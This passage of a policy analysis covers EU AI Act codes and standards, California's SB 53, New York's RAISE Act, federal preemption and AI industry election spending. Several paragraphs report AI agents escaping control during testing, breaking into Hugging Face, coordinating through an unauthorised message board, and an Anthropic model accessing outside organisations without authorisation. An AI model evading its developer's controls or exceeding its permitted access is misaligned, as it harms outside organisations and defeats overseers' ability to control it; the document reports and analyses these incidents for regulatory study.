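This is still better evidence of capture than a count of lobbying meetings, because it traces a particular clause from a company's request to the next draft. It also gives some support to the fear that attention to extreme risks displaces attention to present harms. Two large developers asked to be excused from a duty on discrimination and succeeded, while the duty on loss of control stayed. But they had not offered to accept the loss-of-control duty in exchange. Developers complained about the code as a whole, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

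The final version of the code didn't satisfy the industry either. CCIA Europe, a trade association, said in *AI Act* (2025) that it still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. The safety chapter's drafters, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, admitted to difficult trade-offs but thought it was the best framework of its kind.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after the campaign to leave their models unregulated. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had by then said that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation.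 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, as it does every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

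A company that signs and follows the code can use this to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories don't get immunity. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the code, so they have some say in its interpretation.

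Developers could bargain over the text because signing was voluntary. Before the third draft, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. A campaigner said the drafters had to give the companies "enough to get them to sign", because a code without them would be a joke. The developers' leverage was limited, though, because any that refused to sign would still face the Act, with less certainty about how to comply.

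### The standards committees

For high-risk uses such as hiring software, two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the details. Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set general requirements for products such as toys and left the technical specifications to committees. Once the Commission has accepted a specification as a "harmonised standard", a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Manufacturers may prove safety in another way, but few do, because if they follow the standard, a regulator who disagrees with it has to show why it falls short.

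This presumption is stronger than anything the code offers, and it makes the committees powerful. National bodies send the experts and cast the votes. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part at the European level but not vote, and few can spare an employee for several hours a week over some years. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that a large technology company might have one employee on a group and six or seven consultants, who didn't have to name their clients. The participant thought the process was so captured that the AI standards would fall far short of the spirit of the Act. This account comes from one anonymous person, and the committees' confidentiality rules make it hard to check.

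The standards were also late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. The committees writing them had to reach consensus among national delegations on subjects with little settled practice, such as how to measure bias, while the Act itself was still changing.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws. The proposal tied the delay to the readiness of the standards, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the version the EU adopted moved the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that help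 write a standard can therefore gain from finishing it late, although the committees had enough legitimate reasons for delay. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the omnibus with what technology companies had asked for. This comparison can show that the Commission and the companies wanted the same thing, but not that one persuaded the other.

The omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, so the EU began enforcing its rules on weapons and loss of control more than a year before its rules on biased hiring software. But the omnibus didn't postpone all action on present harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent.

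### A public taskforce on testing

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose a different way to write standards for testing general-purpose models. Vetted independent researchers would maintain the standards from within bodies the Act created, possibly its scientific panel or its advisory forum, where CEN has a permanent seat. They would revise the standards as models changed, because rigid standards could do more harm than good while the science of testing is so young.

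The proposal sets four requirements for a test. Its result should be true of the model under test conditions (internal validity) and predict what happens outside them (external validity). Other people should get the same result from the same materials (reproducibility) and be able to run the test on their own equipment (portability). Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's testing of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests as an example of a failure. Anyone who downloads the model can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so the results are a poor measure of the real danger.

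Such a standard would specify sample size, among other things. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with only the internet, and that access to a model doubles this to 20%. If testers put 50 people in each group, a conventional significance test will miss the difference about 70% of the time. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Without a standard, a developer can run the smaller test and truthfully report that it found no significant effect.

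The final code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and it defines reproducibility in nearly the same words as the proposal. It lets the developer choose how to achieve all three.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to punish developers who break the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million.

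The Office prefers to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first choice. This suits a regulator that is still learning from the companies, though the FAA's experience with Boeing shows the danger of relying on what a company chooses to disclose. Staffing also constrains the Office. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

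On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had first reviewed documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient. On 4 December Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

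Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts models used in research and development before release. This exemption is close to what Microsoft had asked for in 2023. Both companies signed a code that covers development as well as sale, but the AI Office can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the exemption applies, the Office cannot punish a developer that loses control of a model in its own laboratory, however much damage the model does outside it.

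## The California and New York laws built on developers' own safety policies

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine them if they mislead the public or break their own rules. The law doesn't ban dangerous models, require a way to shut them down or force developers to hire auditors.

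### What SB 53 requires

The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

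- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The harm must come from a single incident, so thefts totaling $2 billion wouldn't count if a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal the money in small sums. Harm from information people can find without an AI model doesn't count either.

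A large developer's framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, responds when a model crosses one, uses outside testers and protects model weights. It must also cover risks from models used inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

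Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

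| | Company that only builds on other firms' models | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Report on each new model | No | Short, with basics such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and outside testing |
| Incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
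| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | None | None | $1 million per violation |

California's law protects whistleblowers only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on older, narrower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Eligible employees are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Like SB 1047, the law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed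 the employee anyway.

Only the attorney general can seek fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover. As a hypothetical example, if running the tests promised in a framework would delay a model by a month and cost $50 million in sales, skipping them and paying the fine would be cheaper unless the attorney general could prove 50 separate violations. Bad publicity probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

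### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature later amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

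| | Version passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that had spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
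| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York changed which companies its law covers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the old and new fines. The switch from spending to revenue matters most for start-ups with rich investors. A start-up that spent $300 million on computing before selling anything would have had to meet all the duties in the original bill, but only has to meet the lighter ones in the final version.

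New York kept two advantages over California. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has tested it yet.

### Making companies keep their word

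Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its safety framework without breaking any law on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill, like SB 1047 before it, as codifying the companies' own promises in order "to establish a level playing field". A company that kept its promises would no longer be at a disadvantage to one that quietly broke them.

The law still leaves the content of those promises to the companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version prescribed no standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risk. The final law is the same in this respect. SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for misdescribing its precautions, but not for choosing poor ones.

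Newsom's expert group argued for this approach after the veto, saying that published methods give legislators evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on the same grounds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

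Developers may respond by promising less. Suppose company A promises in its framework not to release a model unless its filters block 99% of test questions about pathogens, while company B promises only "appropriate" filters. If both release models with filters that block 95%, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. This gives A a good reason to remove the number from the next version of its framework.

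Under SB 53, a developer that changes its safety framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. Anthropic also keeps the framework it wrote for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Other developers could likewise put their more ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce. Developers would still have to be truthful in such a document, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers anything a frontier developer says publicly.

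The state can't easily tell whether a developer follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Wiener added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025, but legislators removed them in September, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final law only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. This is the weakest part of "trust but verify", because the state can't verify much about a company's tests if it sees only what the company sends.

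The law may also be harder to tighten than its supporters suggest. An earlier version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. The legislature has to pass any changes, which would give developers another chance to lobby against them.

### Who wanted SB 53

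Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that Anthropic also wanted more detailed testing requirements and better compute thresholds, so it wanted a somewhat stricter law than the one that passed.

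OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or agreed to tests by the federal government. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have required little of the company. SB 53 includes a limited version of this idea, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict.

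Meta also lobbied against SB 53. When Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation, and OpenAI welcomed the possibility of harmonising it with federal rules. The companies gave up nothing by making these statements, since the bill was already law, and both had lobbied against it while they could still influence the text.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, still objected to SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the bill made some allowances for start-ups but argued that any state law on how companies develop AI would squeeze them out and entrench the biggest firms. The firm's lawyers had also argued that state AI laws may violate the US Constitution by burdening trade between states, an objection that would apply even to a law that exempted every start-up.

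### David Sacks and Jack Clark

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the dispute over Anthropic's motives reached the White House. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people facing advanced AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark were real creatures, and he urged the public to demand more information from AI companies.

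David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack perplexing. In a longer reply on 21 October, Dario Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense for the company. Reid Hoffman, an investor who sits on Microsoft's board, defended Anthropic as one of the more responsible developers.

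Sacks was wrong about where the state bills came from. MultiState (2025), which tracks legislation, counted 1,102 state AI bills that year. Only about a dozen, or 1%, concerned AI safety in this sense, while 320 dealt with deepfakes. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Wiener introduced the bill in January, eight months before Anthropic endorsed it.

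The charge that established companies wrote SB 53 to keep start-ups out is also weak, because the law requires little of start-ups. A start-up that builds an app on Claude or GPT has no duties under it. One that trains its own frontier model has only the lighter duties and faces no fine for failing to publish or report. Even a start-up with billions from investors would be exempt from the framework requirement if it had no sales.

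Amodei's answer is weaker for companies just above the limit. If complying cost $5 million a year, like the licence in the earlier example, a developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 0.8% of it, while one with $10 billion would pay 0.05%. That favours the largest firms, although Anthropic was much smaller than Google. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said Anthropic did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". The second half of the remark suggests concern for the company's reputation, but the exemption helps small firms whatever the motive.

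Sacks's argument about influence had more merit. In July 2025 Anthropic published its own model for a transparency law, which CSIS notes was explicitly meant to inform debates over the state bills. SB 53 closely resembles that model and requires little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. CSIS describes a wider pattern in which states' strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

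There is better evidence that companies weakened SB 53 than that they used it against competitors. Villpress notes in *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* that technology companies had long fought compulsory audits, and Winshell (2025) says in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying weakened the law. If this was capture, the resulting law requires too little of large companies, which is a different problem from the excessive burden on small companies that Sacks complained about.

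### The law's first year

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with California's law, on 19 December 2025. The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. Developers' incident reports are confidential, and the number filed is not yet public. The state's annual summaries begin in January 2027.

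In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold. The attack injured nobody, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. That comes closer to the law's category on deception, but the category also requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Late amendments may be why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

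OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed a year earlier. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems and expose their confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

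OpenAI had just paid for much of this itself. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, another technology executive, warned that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals, since it was already working to satisfy the rule and they might not be. But the rule would also have made OpenAI legally responsible for the kind of monitoring it had failed to do in July. OpenAI may have wanted both to prevent another attack and to make its rivals bear the same costs.

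California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. He then sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal safety policies, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details.

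The complaint's caption lists California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair-competition claims can draw on breaches of other statutes. Either way, the state had to rely on older and broader laws for its main response to the attack, which it could do because SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. If Bonta's account is correct, it also shows that a reporting law with a high threshold can reveal little, since the state was still seeking details of most of the incidents by subpoena.

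Ziosi thinks California should make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, develop better outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several people involved in the report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's expert group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Such moves give the state expertise it badly needs and give companies people who understand the regulators. Scholars of regulatory capture worry about these moves even when a report discloses them, as this one does.

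### Other states

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires outside audits, which the California and New York laws do not. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require them, but it was not close to passing when CSIS compared the bills in June. Massachusetts's S. 2630, like California's law, only requires developers to say whether they used outside evaluators.

None of the three enacted laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that newer state bills had also dropped liability for developers, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Dropping liability provisions does not itself protect developers from lawsuits. California's SB 813 proposed that protection for certified models, but legislators removed it.

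On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session, legislators proposed stricter rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two of SB 53's three original sponsors, Encode and Secure AI Project, as backers of the new bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed AB 1, subject to technical corrections, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". A more drastic bill, SB 27, would limit how quickly developers could advance their models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law could override some of the proposed requirements before California can enforce them.

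## Lobbying and election money in the fight over state AI laws

Congress can override California's and New York's AI laws, which is called preemption. Several large developers have asked for preemption since 2025. Some of the industry's executives and investors have also funded election campaigns to bring it about, while Anthropic has funded their opponents.

### From a ban on state laws to a federal substitute

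In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. Democrats objected, as did many Republican governors and attorneys general. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. He agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, but she then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he had lost.

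President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department judged too burdensome, and asked his advisers to recommend a federal law. But a president can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

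Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two drafts combined preemption of state laws with new federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one in June. Senators were still negotiating the other, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

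| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Stop enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and withhold some federal money | A request for a draft law |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Bar laws on the development of AI models for three years | Duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
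| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models |

The June draft was much narrower than the 2025 clause, which had threatened state laws on both present harms and extreme risk. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft's ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models". That phrase describes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act well, but not a law against deepfakes or biased hiring software. The draft would mainly have removed the few state laws on extreme risk and replaced them with federal duties on the same subject, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought these duties did too little.

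The Senate draft might have left developers with stricter rules than any state had imposed, because neither California nor New York can stop a company from releasing a model. Whether supporting preemption means supporting weak regulation therefore depends on what Congress offers in exchange, and in 2025 the House had offered nothing.

In December 2026 *Newsweek* still described the federal law as a draft. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so supporters of preemption will soon need Democratic votes to bring it to the floor.

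### What the developers asked for

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its plans for AI, and several developers asked for federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, and Google asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier models. In its submission, Anthropic asked for more government testing of models for national security risks and tighter controls on chip exports, but not for preemption.

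The companies also split over the moratorium. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times* the same month, calling ten years "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety practices, and accepted that it could replace state laws. Anthropic and its rivals therefore disagreed less about preemption than about whether federal rules had to come first.

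The companies' best argument is that nobody trains a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, though most Americans can't vote for its legislature. The cost of complying depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with one state's law costs a developer $5 million. If the other 49 states copy that law and each copy adds $200,000 in paperwork, the developer pays another $9.8 million. If each of those states writes a different law that costs as much as the first, the developer pays another $245 million. So far the laws on frontier models have been close to the cheaper case, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's.

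Dickinson wants fewer new laws at any level, partly because the "Googles and Facebooks of the world" will probably influence the rules meant to constrain them. But several of the same companies lobbied for the moratorium, which would have left the country with fewer laws. If their influence is a reason to distrust new laws, it is equally a reason to distrust a ban on them.

### Who paid for the campaigns

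Most of the election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's largest network of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had fought SB 1047 and SB 53, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

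Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the Leading the Future network and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Around the middle of the year, a tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs. Part of the difference may be pledges that donors had not yet paid. The network also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors.

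A rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a condition has less effect than it seems to. If a group plans to split $30 million of its own equally between policy research and candidate advertisements, a gift that covers the research lets it spend all $30 million on advertisements.

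Meta set up its own committees, mostly for state elections. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists one in Texas, one in Illinois and two others holding $65 million between them. As of June, those two were still dormant, and Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total. Their known reserves may still influence legislators who are deciding whether to sponsor a bill.

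The AI industry is hard to treat as having a single interest, because one developer's president and another developer are paying for opposing campaigns. In his theory of capture, Stigler assumed that an industry's members mostly want the same thing from the state. Anyone alleging capture here has to specify which company would benefit and from which rule.

Either side of the split could be acting out of self-interest. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so similar laws would require few changes from it, while Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many start-ups that would rather have no such laws. Donations also don't always match a company's position. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and in August 2026, while Leading the Future was campaigning for a national rulebook, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

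### What the money bought

By election day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculates from federal filings that $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The largest sums went into a contest between Democrats, where money spent attacking one candidate would count as helping another, so the imbalance doesn't mean that the industry preferred Democrats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, looks only at groups that promote AI and finds that they spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

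That contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's election spending as an attempt to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

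The sums below come from Stan's election report and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
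| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favours stronger regulation, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the primary but lost the general election |

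These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety laws. Four of the five losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats took Congress, and Stan cites *Fortune*'s finding that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. When AI came up, the subject was often data centres rather than frontier models. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

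Leading the Future became more cautious after New York. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Backing candidates who are bound to win can make sense. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, uses Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, as an example. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92%, which may frighten legislators who don't check which races it won. The money also rewards allies who will be writing laws with or without it.

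A poor election result is weak evidence that the spending had no influence. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may decide not to introduce a bill like the RAISE Act, and that decision would leave no record. But the legislator would also have seen Public First spend nearly twice as much to defend Bores. The filings alone can't show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a change in policy, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed the national rulebook that Leading the Future wanted.

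### Influence outside elections

Elections are only one way of influencing policy, and perhaps not the main one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, who named several channels of influence besides agenda-setting. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten named academic capture, in which companies shape research by funding it or hiring researchers. Nine named information management, or control over what officials learn. Seven named officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven named influence over the media.

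These figures show how many experts thought of a channel, not how well it works. Experts may also notice lobbying more easily than less visible influences, such as an official's admiration for a famous engineer. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and better access for civil society groups, all of which would make officials less dependent on the companies.

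Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use protective technology to weaken oversight. Some techniques may take an activity outside existing law. In federated learning, for example, people's devices train a model using data that stay on the device, so a company can argue that rules about collecting personal data don't apply to it. Other practices, such as safety evaluations and alignment training, may steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

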